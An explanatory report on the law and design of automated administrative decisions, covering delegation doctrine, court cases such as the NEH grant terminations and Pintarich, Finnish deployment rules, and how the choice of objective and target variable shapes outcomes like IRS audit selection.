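# Human responsibility for the objectives of automated administrative decisions

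## The parts of an automated decision and the law that governs it

An automated administrative decision is a decision by a public body that software makes or helps to make. In this report, "agency" means any public body that takes decisions under legal powers, such as a tax office, welfare department, housing authority or planning board. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on administrative law for its member states, distinguishes partially automated decisions, in which software supports an official, from fully automated ones, in which the agency leaves the whole procedure to software.

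The practice is older than the current interest in AI. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017), an article on whether US law permits agencies to rely on machine learning, describes how the Internal Revenue Service began in 2001 to choose tax returns for human examination using an algorithm that accounted for the chance of abuse and the money at stake. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45% of the 142 most significant US federal departments and agencies had experimented with AI, for work ranging from picking targets for investigation to handling disability claims.

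A machine cannot answer for a mistake, so the Council of Europe holds the agency fully responsible for a decision made by an algorithm, just as if an official had made it. An official who decides a case on paper can usually explain what she was trying to achieve and why she drew the line where she did, but in an automated procedure other people may have settled those points months earlier, in a specification, a set of training data or a sentence typed into a chatbot. To find where this happened, one has to know what the law requires of an agency and which choices go into the software.

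### What the law asks of an agency

An agency has only the powers that the law gives it. A statute usually names who may act, for what purposes and by what steps, and an act outside those limits is unlawful because it is *ultra vires*, or beyond the agency's powers. For example, the US statute that created the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship, lets the Endowment's chairperson make grants for ten listed purposes. The chairperson may not approve or reject an application until a council made up mostly of private citizens has made a recommendation or has let a reasonable time pass without making one. The council may transfer its part in the decision to the chairperson, which lawyers call delegation, but only for applications of $30,000 or less.

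In April 2025, employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, ended more than 1,400 of the Endowment's grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled the terminations unlawful. She found that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE's employees had made the decisions without statutory authority. The acting chairperson's name on the termination letters did not supply that authority, because he had done little more than let them use his name.

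An official must also use a power for the purpose for which the legislature granted it. The Council of Europe gives the example of a village mayor who refuses someone a licence to run a bar because the mayor owns a competing one. The mayor has the power to refuse licences, but not for that reason, and French law treats the refusal as a misuse of power. An objective written into software is open to the same complaint if it serves a purpose other than the one for which the power was granted.

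Agencies exercise their powers through general rules and through decisions in single cases. A general rule, such as a requirement that claimants report a rise in income within 30 days, applies to everyone who fits its description. A decision in a single case applies the law to one person, such as a claimant who reported late and now owes $200. In the United States, regulations that an agency issues with authority from Congress have the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2019) explains that the more precise a statute's directions are, the less policy the agency can make through regulations and the less room it has for objectives of its own. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out the procedure for making these rules, called rulemaking. *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017) reports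 that the vast majority of rules go through the Act's "notice-and-comment" form. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and then issues the final text.

Federal agencies decide individual cases, from benefit applications to alleged violations of federal law, in a process American lawyers call adjudication. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (2021) reports that the vast majority of this work happens without the courtroom-like procedure that the Act sets out. Software makes it harder to tell a rule from a decision in a single case. A clerk who wrongly treats late reporting as fraud affects one file, but a programmer who writes the same view into the code changes the outcome for every late reporter. The code then has the effect of a general rule, even if the agency never went through rulemaking.

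Statutes often leave officials discretion, which is room to choose between several lawful outcomes. US lawyers also use the word more narrowly for choices that courts normally will not examine, such as where to send inspectors. Coglianese and Lehr therefore expect little legal resistance to an algorithm that picks inspection sites, although they accept that discriminatory selection could still be unlawful. They expect the hard questions to arise when software determines, rather than merely informs, an outcome that courts can review.

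When officials deny a benefit or otherwise affect someone's rights, the law generally requires them to explain why, as Engstrom and colleagues note. For automated decisions, the Council of Europe asks for reasons that cover both the algorithm's logic and the decision in the individual case, and it considers a generic account of how the software works inadequate. Without such reasons, a person can hardly discover that the agency relied on something irrelevant.

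She must also have a chance to answer. Due process under the US Constitution requires the government to give a person fair procedure before taking away an interest that the law protects. Other legal systems have similar requirements. Under the European right to be heard, the agency must warn the person in good time, disclose the facts, evidence and legal basis on which it means to act, and let her respond before it decides.

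Finally, she can go to court. In judicial review, a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. The Constitution limits federal courts in the United States to genuine disputes, which it calls "cases" or "controversies". The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2016) describes the Administrative Procedure Act as perhaps the most prominent modern way to challenge an agency in those courts.

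### Seven parts of one decision

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year. It overpays 4,000 of them: 3,000 by an average of $200 and 1,000 by an average of $3,000. Nobody knows beforehand which claims these are. Staff can do 5,000 full reviews a year, in which an official works through the whole file. The agency wants software to choose which claims staff should review.

The agency's managers must first set an objective, which is what the system is built to maximise or minimise, stated so that someone can measure it. "Find as many overpaid claims as possible" and "recover as much overpaid money as possible" both qualify, though they are different objectives. "Reduce error" is too vague to measure. If the software is to predict anything, it also needs a target variable, the recorded quantity that it learns to predict and that stands in for what the agency cares about.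 The agency's records list only the overpayments that reviewers found in earlier years, in the claims they happened to open, so a system trained on them predicts what reviewers tended to find.

The inputs are the facts about each claim that go into the software. These might include reported income, payroll records, household size and the date of the last change. Choosing them is partly a legal matter, because an agency must not base its decisions on irrelevant factors. The parameters are the values and weights that turn inputs into an output. A mismatch between payroll and reported income might add ten points to a claim's score, and a recent change of address might add two. The threshold is the score above which the agency treats a claim differently. Managers could set it so that the number of claims above it matches the number staff can review, or they could first decide how much suspicion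 justifies a review and then see how many claims qualify.

A high score has no effect until the agency attaches an action to it, such as an official opening the file, the software stopping a payment, or a letter going out to demand money back. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of the US agency that oversees pipeline safety, which could use forecasts of accident risk to decide where to send inspectors, or could connect the forecasts to remote valves and shut down a section of pipeline with no person involved. An output is advisory if an official weighs it with other material before deciding, and decisive if it settles the case in law or in practice.

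The last part is the route to a hearing, which includes how the claimant learns of the action and its grounds and how she reaches someone with the authority to change the result. Designers can easily overlook it because it lies outside the software and does not affect the score.

### Who writes each part

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types by what each allows officials and citizens to do. Three kinds are enough to show who writes what. In a rule-based system, software applies if-then rules that people wrote in advance. In a learned system, an algorithm derives the weights from data. In the case of a language model, an outside company has usually trained the system on a vast body of general text, and an agency steers it with a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary words.

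| Part | Rule-based system | Learned system | Language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Officials, often only implicitly, through the rules they choose | Officials and developers, as a quantity to optimise | Whoever writes the prompt, on top of the provider's training |
| Target variable | Usually none | Officials and developers, from the records available | Usually none; the question in the prompt takes its place |
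| Inputs | Officials and programmers | Developers offer a set; the algorithm settles how much each one counts | Whoever assembles the text about each case |
| Parameters | Officials and programmers, value by value | The algorithm, from the data | The provider's training; the agency adds only words |
| Threshold | Officials | Officials | Whoever writes the prompt, often in a single phrase |
| Action | Officials, within the statute | Officials, within the statute | Officials, within the statute |
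| Route to a hearing | Legislature, courts and officials | Legislature, courts and officials | Legislature, courts and officials |

People write every value in a rule-based system, but that does not guarantee that the right people wrote them or that anyone understands the whole system. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the software that Florida, Texas and California have used to determine eligibility for public benefits. Its failures typically came from incorrectly coded rules and from policy that was distorted when it was translated into code. Nobody can hold the full logic of thousands of intersecting rules in mind. Even one plain rule can have effects that its author never considered. For example, if someone sets a parameter that denies a benefit to anyone with more than six continuous months of unemployment, the rule may shut out women who have taken maternity leave.

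Nobody picks the weights in a learned system. Coglianese and Lehr illustrate this with software that reads handwritten digits on mail. Developers give an algorithm many images labelled with the correct digit and choose a performance criterion, or objective function, which here is how often the algorithm recognises a digit correctly. The algorithm goes through the images repeatedly, trying different mathematical descriptions of the shapes and keeping those that lower the error rate. The benefits agency would supply old claims together with what reviewers found in them. If a change of address added two points to a claim's score, no official would have decided that it should, but officials would still have chosen the old claims, the target variable, the objective and the threshold.

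People can read some of the resulting models but not others. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each factor a weight, so an auditor can see which factors raise a score. A random forest averages the predictions of thousands of branching decision trees, so reading one tree doesn't show how the whole forest reaches its prediction. The sources classify regression differently. Coglianese and Lehr separate ordinary regression from machine learning because an analyst specifies the form of the equation beforehand, whereas Rystrøm and colleagues count the Allegheny model as a system that learns its rules from data. The second usage is more helpful for tracing responsibility, because in both designs the weights come from past records and no official wrote them.

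An agency that uses a language model also gives up control of the training, and can be left controlling very little. The termination of the humanities grants is unusually well documented because the judge had the spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The Endowment's staff had already marked which grants they thought touched on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then reviewed the grants they had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no, followed by an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters.

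Most of the seven parts are visible in that procedure. Fox testified that the aim of this second round was to identify more grants to terminate. The inputs were the summaries in a spreadsheet, and neither he nor his colleague read the applications. The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as it could be. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term, so its meaning depended on the model's training. Leaving the term undefined was a human choice, just as setting a number in a benefits formula is. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied cities over building codes. Fox put the answers into the lists he used to select grants for termination. The Endowment's acting chairperson received those lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

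Newer systems reduce the agency's control over the action too. The systems that Rystrøm and colleagues call agentic are mostly language models that have access to other software and can carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, as such a system, so that it can query public databases while handling a citizen's question. Officials decide which databases and tools the system can access, but they may not have chosen the sequence of steps it takes in a given case.

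Coglianese and Lehr wrote in 2017 that however independently an algorithm runs, people must still decide how to specify it, deploy it and fit it into the wider administrative procedure. They also wrote that algorithms do not set their own objective functions, and their argument that US law can accommodate such systems depends partly on this point. The steps below examine what this requires of the people who make those decisions.

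## Checking that the law allows automation

Before officials choose an objective, they have to find out whether the law allows automation. Many statutes don't address this directly because legislators assumed that a person would decide. A phrase such as "the Secretary shall determine" leaves open how much of that determination the Secretary may delegate to software.

Judges, legislators and scholars disagree about which part of a decision has to be human. Suppose the benefits agency in the previous section wanted software to demand repayment from claimants without an official opening the file. On one view, people need only set the objective, so managers could let a learned system send the demands once they had decided what it should maximise or minimise. On a stricter view, people must write every rule the software applies, which would exclude a system that learned its weights from old claims.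 On the strictest view, a person must decide each case, so the software could only help.

### A human-set objective is enough

Coglianese and Lehr defend this view for US federal agencies. Their argument starts from the Constitution, which gives all legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court nevertheless lets Congress delegate rulemaking power to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. This limit, called the nondelegation doctrine, is loose. The Court has accepted a statute that told an agency only to act in the "public interest", and it has struck down statutes under the doctrine only a couple of times, all during the New Deal of the 1930s.

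Coglianese and Lehr apply the doctrine to an extreme case, in which Congress expressly lets software choose a regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration might simulate several possible rules, using a learned system to predict how employers would respond to each. The software would then pick the rule whose effects came closest to a goal the agency had set.

They argue that automation is lawful because a guiding principle requires an agency's actions to serve some goal, and an objective function is a goal in mathematical form. No learned system can work without one. If "public interest" is clear enough for the courts, a precise and measurable goal must be too. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) also expects that automation could push Congress towards clearer goals than even a revived nondelegation doctrine would, because software needs a principle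 that can be stated mathematically.

Courts distrust statutes that give lawmaking power to private parties, chiefly because private parties have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm has no such interests and optimises whatever its makers specify. Their argument depends on authorised government officials specifying the objective. In a footnote, they suggest that a system might deserve closer scrutiny from courts if only junior staff had chosen its objective.

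Coglianese and Lehr also compare software with a measuring instrument. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, a federal appeals court considered the Federal Communications Commission's rules on how many radio stations one company could own in a local market. The Commission relied on audience figures from Arbitron, a private company. The court saw no improper delegation, because Arbitron only supplied a way to measure market concentration and the Commission still judged whether a combination of stations served the public interest. Similarly, they write, food safety officials who use a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish haven't delegated anything to it.

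Finally, officials draw up the options from which the software chooses, and they can reject its choice, change its specification or switch it off. Courts have let private parties propose regulations where the agency could approve, reject or modify the proposal. Coglianese and Lehr concede that a very fast system may leave officials no time to intervene, but they expect correcting it afterwards to be enough in most cases.

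Congress rarely mentions algorithms. More often, a statute gives power to a named official, who then decides to use a machine-learning system. Lawyers call this further transfer of power subdelegation, and whether it is lawful depends on the wording of the statute. Coglianese and Lehr see no general obstacle to using such systems, since administrators already rely on aides and instruments whose results they can override.

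The thermometer comparison is the weakest part of this argument. An inspector can check one thermometer against another because temperature is defined independently of any particular device. Nobody has an independent measure of whether a claim is suspicious, so the benefits agency could test its scores only against its own past reviews. Coglianese says that an agency could validate a system by showing that it meets its objective at least as well as the existing process does. That test can show that the system meets the objective officials specified, but not that the objective is what the statute requires.

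*Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) gives an example in which the objective is lawful but the result probably isn't. An agency wants to license safe long-haul truck drivers, and software finds that accidents are correlated with credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The prediction might be quite accurate, even though a driver who raised her credit score to keep her licence would drive no better. Bell expects courts to strike down a licensing rule based on this prediction unless the agency could explain why these traits bear on driving, and disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr on this point.

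Bell also casts doubt on the power to reject. An official who doesn't know how much weight the software gave to a factor can't tell whether it gave too much. Even the head of the agency may be unable to work out exactly what policy the system applies, and has to depend on data specialists to manage it. Bell connects this with *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB*, a Supreme Court case about an employer who refused to bargain with a union. The labour board's announced standard required an employer to have a reasonable doubt about the union's majority support, but in practice the board required proof that the union had lost it. The Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. In Bell's view, a learned system does the same thing, because it consistently applies a hidden standard that it has derived itself.

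Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, reply to Coglianese and Lehr. They doubt that a quantity for a machine to maximise has anything in common with a principle addressed to officials. Their main objection is that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the test for lawful delegation with the reasons for permitting it. Courts tolerate delegation because agencies can develop expertise, fit decisions to circumstances and respond when conditions change. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up these advantages when it hands decisions to software its staff don't understand, and that Congress could just as well hire the software vendor directly.

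Calo and Citron's evidence includes Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled residents with an algorithm. The system cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how it worked, and the agency and its partners admitted missing errors that the residents' side found. Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits may reveal only the worst systems and that most of their examples come from states. They also accept that officials could, in principle, become experts in the software they use, although two decades of experience make them sceptical.

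*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out, however, that Congress often creates an agency because it can't follow what is happening in a field. Administrative law then uses procedural requirements to make up for the missing knowledge. By the same reasoning, an agency head doesn't need to understand a model's mathematics, as long as someone has tested the model and can report what policy it applies. Arkansas had no procedure for such testing and reporting. Calo and Citron's objection is therefore stronger against agencies that automate without developing the means to supervise than against automation itself.

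Coglianese and Lehr's view of subdelegation also relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They found it hard to see how a court could reject a decision to use machine learning as unreasonable, though they warned that the standard might change. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Now, if a statute says that the Secretary shall determine who is disabled, a judge will decide whether software may make that determination, and the agency's own reading counts only as far as it persuades her.

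Congress can still leave choices to an agency, either expressly or through words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", and judges must respect that. They must then determine the boundaries of the agency's authority and make sure that it engaged in reasoned decision-making within those boundaries. The Court cites *Allentown Mack*, which Bell relies on, for the reasoned decision-making requirement. The constitutional part of Coglianese and Lehr's argument never depended on *Chevron* and is persuasive, mostly because the nondelegation doctrine demands so little. But that part does not establish whether an agency's particular statute allows automation, or whether a court will accept the standard that the software applies.

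### People must write every rule

European law has tended to require more than an objective. The best-known case began in Italy with a 2015 recruitment plan, under which the education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country. The software sent some of them to provinces far from those they had requested, and nobody could explain why. They sued the ministry, and the case reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

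In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State accepted automation and even welcomed it for standardised procedures that involve a great deal of data and no discretion. It treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule that people write and the machine applies. Officials must therefore weigh the competing interests when they write the rule, and must leave the computer no discretion. The rule must produce a definite result for every possible case, including improbable ones. People must be able to find out how it works, and judges must be able to review it as they would any other administrative rule. The judges held that the procedure was unlawful because the ministry could not show how the software had assigned the posts.

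The same court relaxed one of these limits eight months later. In judgment 8472/2019, also about teachers, it saw no reason in principle to keep software out of discretionary decisions, but it set out three principles for its use. First, people must be able to learn that an automated process affects them and to understand its logic. Second, software must not be the sole maker of a decision that significantly affects someone, so a person must be able to check, confirm or overturn the result. Third, the algorithm must not discriminate. The judges drew on EU data-protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. They also required the authority holding the power to remain answerable for the outcome and to be able to verify that it is logical and lawful.

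Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the agency neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an agency "may" revoke a licence. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a civil service post. Where the law leaves neither, a programmer should be able to translate it into if-then rules, so a learned system would add little, although the section does not expressly require people to write the rules.

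Finland has the most explicit rules on when decisions can be automated. Its government proposed general legislation to parliament in September 2022, and the resulting rules took effect on 1 May 2023 as new chapters of the Administrative Procedure Act and of the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. In lecture slides, the legal researcher Hirvonen (2023) noted that the proposal covered only decisions that rule-based software makes from start to finish. *Automated decision-making*, a guide from the Legal Register Centre, a Finnish justice agency, explains that a case goes to a person if it doesn't meet the conditions for automation. A claimant can also ask for an administrative review of an automated refusal.

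If a case needs further investigation or an individual assessment, the transport and communications agency Traficom passes it to an official. Traficom does not use learning AI to make automated decisions. Finnish Customs takes some suitable cases out of the automated process, partly at random, and handles them manually to check quality. It never imposes sanctions on customers automatically.

A Finnish agency must also make a formal deployment decision before it switches such a system on. Section 28 d of the information management Act, which a compliance-software vendor reproduces in Cyberday's *28 d §: Päätös käyttöönotosta*, lists what the decision must contain:

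- the reasons, including the conditions for deployment and the legal provisions the agency applied
- a list of the documents behind the decision
- the planned starting date and the date of the decision itself
- who made the decision
- a contact point for further information

If a later change requires the agency to reassess those conditions, it must make a new decision. It must keep each decision for at least five years, counted from the start of the calendar year after it retires the system. Under section 28 e, as described in Cyberday's *28 e §: Tiedottaminen*, the agency must publish the current decision on its website. One such decision, dated 14 October 2024, appears on Työmarkkinatori, Finland's public job-market site, and describes the statutory conditions for automation.

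The Finnish rules ban learned systems in fully automated decisions but leave a considerable gap for decisions that software only drafts. At the patent and registration office, PRH, software drafts some decisions that an official then finalises, and the office does not count these as automated decisions under the Act. If a learned system wrote the drafts, the ban wouldn't apply.

The main advantage of rules written by people is that officials, claimants and judges can read them. Such rules can also cover matters that seem to require judgement. Bell describes how the US Social Security Administration turned the last step of its disability assessment into a grid in 1978. At this step, officials decide whether enough jobs exist in the national economy for a person with the claimant's limitations, and the grid gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. A person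 settled the policy once, in public, and officials have applied it to every claimant since.

Simple rules fit some people badly. In 1960 the US aviation regulator barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting airline flights, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell points out that many older pilots had a much lower risk than many younger ones. A system that took account of each pilot's medical records would have made fewer mistakes, and a person could hardly write a rule that takes account of everything in those records.

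Human authorship doesn't prevent bad rules either. Calo and Citron describe MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013 at a cost of nearly $45 million. It spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $3,000 in the first three weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, the formula would give her about $231 for every week, so her truthful report of no income in the other ten weeks would look like a lie. MiDAS automatically treated such cases as fraud. Within two years the state had accused at least 34,000 people, and when it reviewed the fraud findings it reversed 64%. Anyone who had read the formula with such a case in mind could have spotted the mistake, but readable rules help only if somebody checks them against the cases they will apply to.

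### A person must decide each case

Some writers think that certain decisions need a human, however good the software or its rules are. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls these the "non-delegable core". It includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement in context. On this view, an individual decision of this kind is legitimate only if an accountable human is "present in the act of deciding", so evidence that software makes fewer errors would not defeat the claim. Even Coglianese, who thinks a responsible automated state could be more expert and more accountable than the present one, worries that it would lack empathy. He wants the public to keep opportunities to talk to a person who acknowledges their situation.

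In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia also found a requirement for human involvement, but by different reasoning and to the taxpayer's detriment. The taxpayer owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all of the interest. An officer named Celantano handled the request and agreed to give the taxpayer time to pay the tax itself. Celantano then entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter that he didn't read before it went out. The letter said that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. The taxpayer showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

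The tax office later said it had never cancelled the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part. Both sides accepted that if the 2014 letter had contained a decision to cancel the interest, the office had no power to decide again. All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum settled the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against the taxpayer, because they thought a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch between what a letter says and what the official has decided was unlikely to happen often.

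Justice Kerr disagreed. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", given that software already makes decisions with no human mental process behind them. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. In his view, the letter met that test. Celantano was doing his job and had the authority, just as if he had dictated a letter and signed a faulty typescript without checking it. Kerr thought that letting an agency disown an official letter because of what its officer had privately been thinking would undermine basic principles of administrative law. He also noted that the ruling might put the tax office's interests above those of the bank. The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body for tax advisers, reported that in October 2018 the High Court refused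 to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success.

Kerr has the better argument about fully automated systems. If every official decision needed a mental process, a refusal that software issued on its own might not count as a decision unless a statute said that it did. The person it affected could then struggle to find anything to challenge. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, therefore argues for a flexible and modern reading of "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review. The majority did accept that their general description might not suit every issue. A legislature can also deal with the problem directly. Kerr gives the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

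Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows public bodies to use AI to support their decision-making, but they must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person who remains solely responsible for the outcome. They must also ensure that people can learn how the AI works and trace its use. The law adopts the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which centres on software that infers how to produce its outputs. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The 2019 judgments may therefore remain the main guide for a rule-based teacher-placement program, while a learned system that did the same job would need a responsible human decision-maker.

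How much that person must do is a difficult question. In the US humanities case, an official's name on the letters was not enough. Celantano was present throughout and had the authority, but he didn't read what went out. An official who confirms a score without knowing what produced it is in much the same position. But Bell sees reason to believe that letting officials override an algorithm produces no better results than relying on the algorithm alone. A person may still be worth including, because she can answer for the decision and a claimant can argue with her, but it would be a mistake to count on her to make the results more accurate.

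### Checks before an agency starts

No single view holds in every country, and one may apply to an agency's choice of cases to review while another applies to its final decision. The agency's lawyers and managers can mostly settle whether the law allows automation before anyone writes code, by working through the planned system in this order.

1. Find the provision that gives the agency its power, and identify the act that has legal effect. At the benefits agency, choosing which files staff will open doesn't change what a claimant owes, whereas a demand for $3,000 may. The law may allow software to do one and not the other.

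2. Establish who may exercise the power and whether that person can pass it on. The US humanities statute lets the council transfer its role only for small applications, so a system that took over the role for larger ones would fall outside the statute however well it worked.

3. Find out what silence means. In Germany, an agency needs a legal provision that permits full automation. A Finnish agency can rely on the general Act if it meets the conditions. In the United States, the agency should expect a judge to read the statute independently, and in Australia it should look for a provision that gives a computer's output the standing of a decision.

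4. Mark every word in the provision that calls for judgement. In *Pintarich*, the officer could cancel interest if "special circumstances" made it "fair and reasonable", and no programmer could list all such circumstances in advance. Software could calculate the interest while an official decided the request. If the system is to handle routine requests as well, the agency must decide how it will recognise the ones that aren't routine.

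5. Compare the planned objective and rules with the conditions in the statute. If the software could refuse someone who meets all of those conditions, it is applying a requirement that the legislature didn't impose. The agency then needs separate authority for the requirement, and perhaps a rulemaking procedure.

6. Ask the official who will answer for the system to explain a sample of its results without help from the developers. Arkansas would have failed this check before any resident lost care. An official who can't explain the results doesn't yet have a meaningful power to reject them.

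7. Read every letter that the software can send, including the paragraphs that appear only for certain combinations of inputs. For each one, name the decision it communicates and who or what makes that decision.

8. Record the conclusions in a signed and dated document before the system goes live. The five Finnish entries are a good model even where no law requires them. Whoever signs should also state which later changes, such as a new data source or a switch from written rules to learned weights, would mean starting again from the first check.

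## Turning the statute's purpose into an objective

Once an agency knows that the law allows it to automate part of a decision, someone has to give the software an objective. Statutes rarely help much. A benefits statute might say that the agency shall pay eligible claimants what they are entitled to and may review any claim. Officials can work with that purpose, but a computer can't rank 100,000 claims by how well reviewing each one would serve it. People have to replace the purpose, in steps, with a quantity the computer can calculate, and each step can lose part of what the legislature wanted.

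### From purpose to quantity

An agency turns the statutory purpose into a measurable idea, then into a target variable in its records, and finally into the quantity that the system optimises. In the hypothetical benefits agency, the purpose is to pay people the right amount. Managers might turn this into the idea of an overpaid claim, choose "a reviewer recorded an overpayment" as the target variable, and have the software pick the 5,000 claims most likely to result in such a record.

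Reducing a statute's purposes to a measurable concept usually means leaving some of them out. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a study of how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns for audit, notes that the IRS has to raise revenue, deter cheating, limit the burden on taxpayers and reduce improper payments. A concept such as "underreported tax" covers revenue but leaves out most of the other aims.

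A model's target variable can differ from the idea it is meant to capture. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls that idea the "construct" and compares it with the target variable in eight widely used systems. The people who built Allegheny County's model wanted to predict child maltreatment, but their target variable is whether, within two years, the county places a child in foster care or receives several more referrals about the family. Both outcomes depend on officials' decisions and on which families other people report. ImpactPro, a commercial product that selects patients for extra care, predicts health costs instead of medical need. Its score understates the need of patients who have trouble getting treatment, because they cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily.

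Records also contain the effects of earlier decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of readmission. Their risk was low because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The benefits agency could make the same mistake. If clerks had always phoned claimants after a change of address and corrected their files, the records would show few overpayments in that group. Software trained on those records would direct reviewers to other groups. If the agency then stopped the calls to save money, nobody would be looking for the new errors.

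*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats such problems as failures of validity, the social science term for whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. It proposes that developers answer a set of questions about the prediction task and the data, and document their answers. But even with a valid target variable, someone still has to choose how the software ranks claims, for example by the chance of an overpayment, by its expected size or by the money recovered per hour of staff time.

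### Two objectives for 5,000 reviews

The benefits agency makes 3,000 small overpayments, averaging $200, and 1,000 large ones, averaging $3,000. Suppose that a system built to find the most overpaid claims and another built to recover the most money would produce these results:

| Result of 5,000 reviews | Most overpaid claims | Most money |
|---|---|---|
| Small overpayments found | 1,900 | 200 |
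| Large overpayments found | 100 | 600 |
| All overpayments found | 2,000 | 800 |
| Money recovered | $680,000 | $1,840,000 |
| Reviews of people whose claims were correct | 3,000 | 4,200 |

The two systems could use the same data and the same kind of model. They rank claims differently because small errors are easier to predict in this example. A claim with a 60% chance of a $200 overpayment comes near the top of a list ordered by probability, but its expected overpayment is only $120. A claim with a 10% chance of a $3,000 overpayment ranks higher on a list ordered by money because its expected overpayment is $300, although nine out of ten such reviews will find no overpayment. Both systems are far better than picking claims at random, which would find about 200 overpaid claims worth $180,000.

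"Pay the right amount" does not settle which objective to choose, because accuracy can be measured in claims or in dollars. An official who cares about correct payments could prefer a system that fixes 2,000 claims to one that fixes 800. Her colleague could reply that the agency wrongly pays out $3.6 million a year, and that his system recovers about half of it while hers recovers less than a fifth.

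The choice of objective also implies a dollar value for the harm of a needless review, even if nobody states one. Aiming for money brings in an extra $1,160,000 and puts 1,200 more people with correct claims through a full review, which is about $967 per additional needless review. If no other effects mattered, managers who thought a needless review did more than $967 worth of harm should prefer to find the most overpaid claims. They could also subtract a fixed amount from the objective for each needless review, but someone would have to choose the amount, and that choice would be just as political.

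Neither system looks for people the agency has underpaid, although the word "error" seems to include them. Black and colleagues measure underreported tax in dollars and record a taxpayer who reported too much as a negative amount. If the benefits agency did the same, a woman underpaid by $3,000 would count as minus $3,000 and come last in the queue for review. If the target variable were the size of the error in either direction, she would be among the first. That target fits the statute's wording better than either objective in the table, but the agency could adopt it only if its reviewers had already been recording underpayments.

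### What the IRS predicts and whom it audits

The IRS has data on real taxpayers that let researchers test such choices. Ordinary audits cover only returns that examiners had some reason to pick, but under its National Research Program the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Two teams used nearly 72,000 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014, to simulate different ways of choosing returns and see how much unpaid tax each would have found.

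Black and colleagues trained models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the simulated IRS audited the top 0.644%, about 1.1 million people a year, which matched the IRS's average audit rate. One model was a random forest that predicted the chance that a taxpayer had underreported by more than $200. Only 3.5% of its audits went to compliant people. It would have found $3.05 billion a year, almost all from people with low-to-middle and middle incomes, and it selected nobody from the top fifth by income.

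The researchers then trained another random forest to predict the amount of underreporting. It would have found $10.22 billion, and its audit rates rose with income across almost the whole range. But 23.3% of its audits would have gone to compliant people, roughly 220,000 more than before. The IRS would have gained about $32,000 for each additional compliant person audited. The benefits agency faces the same trade-off, but the amount of money per person is very different.

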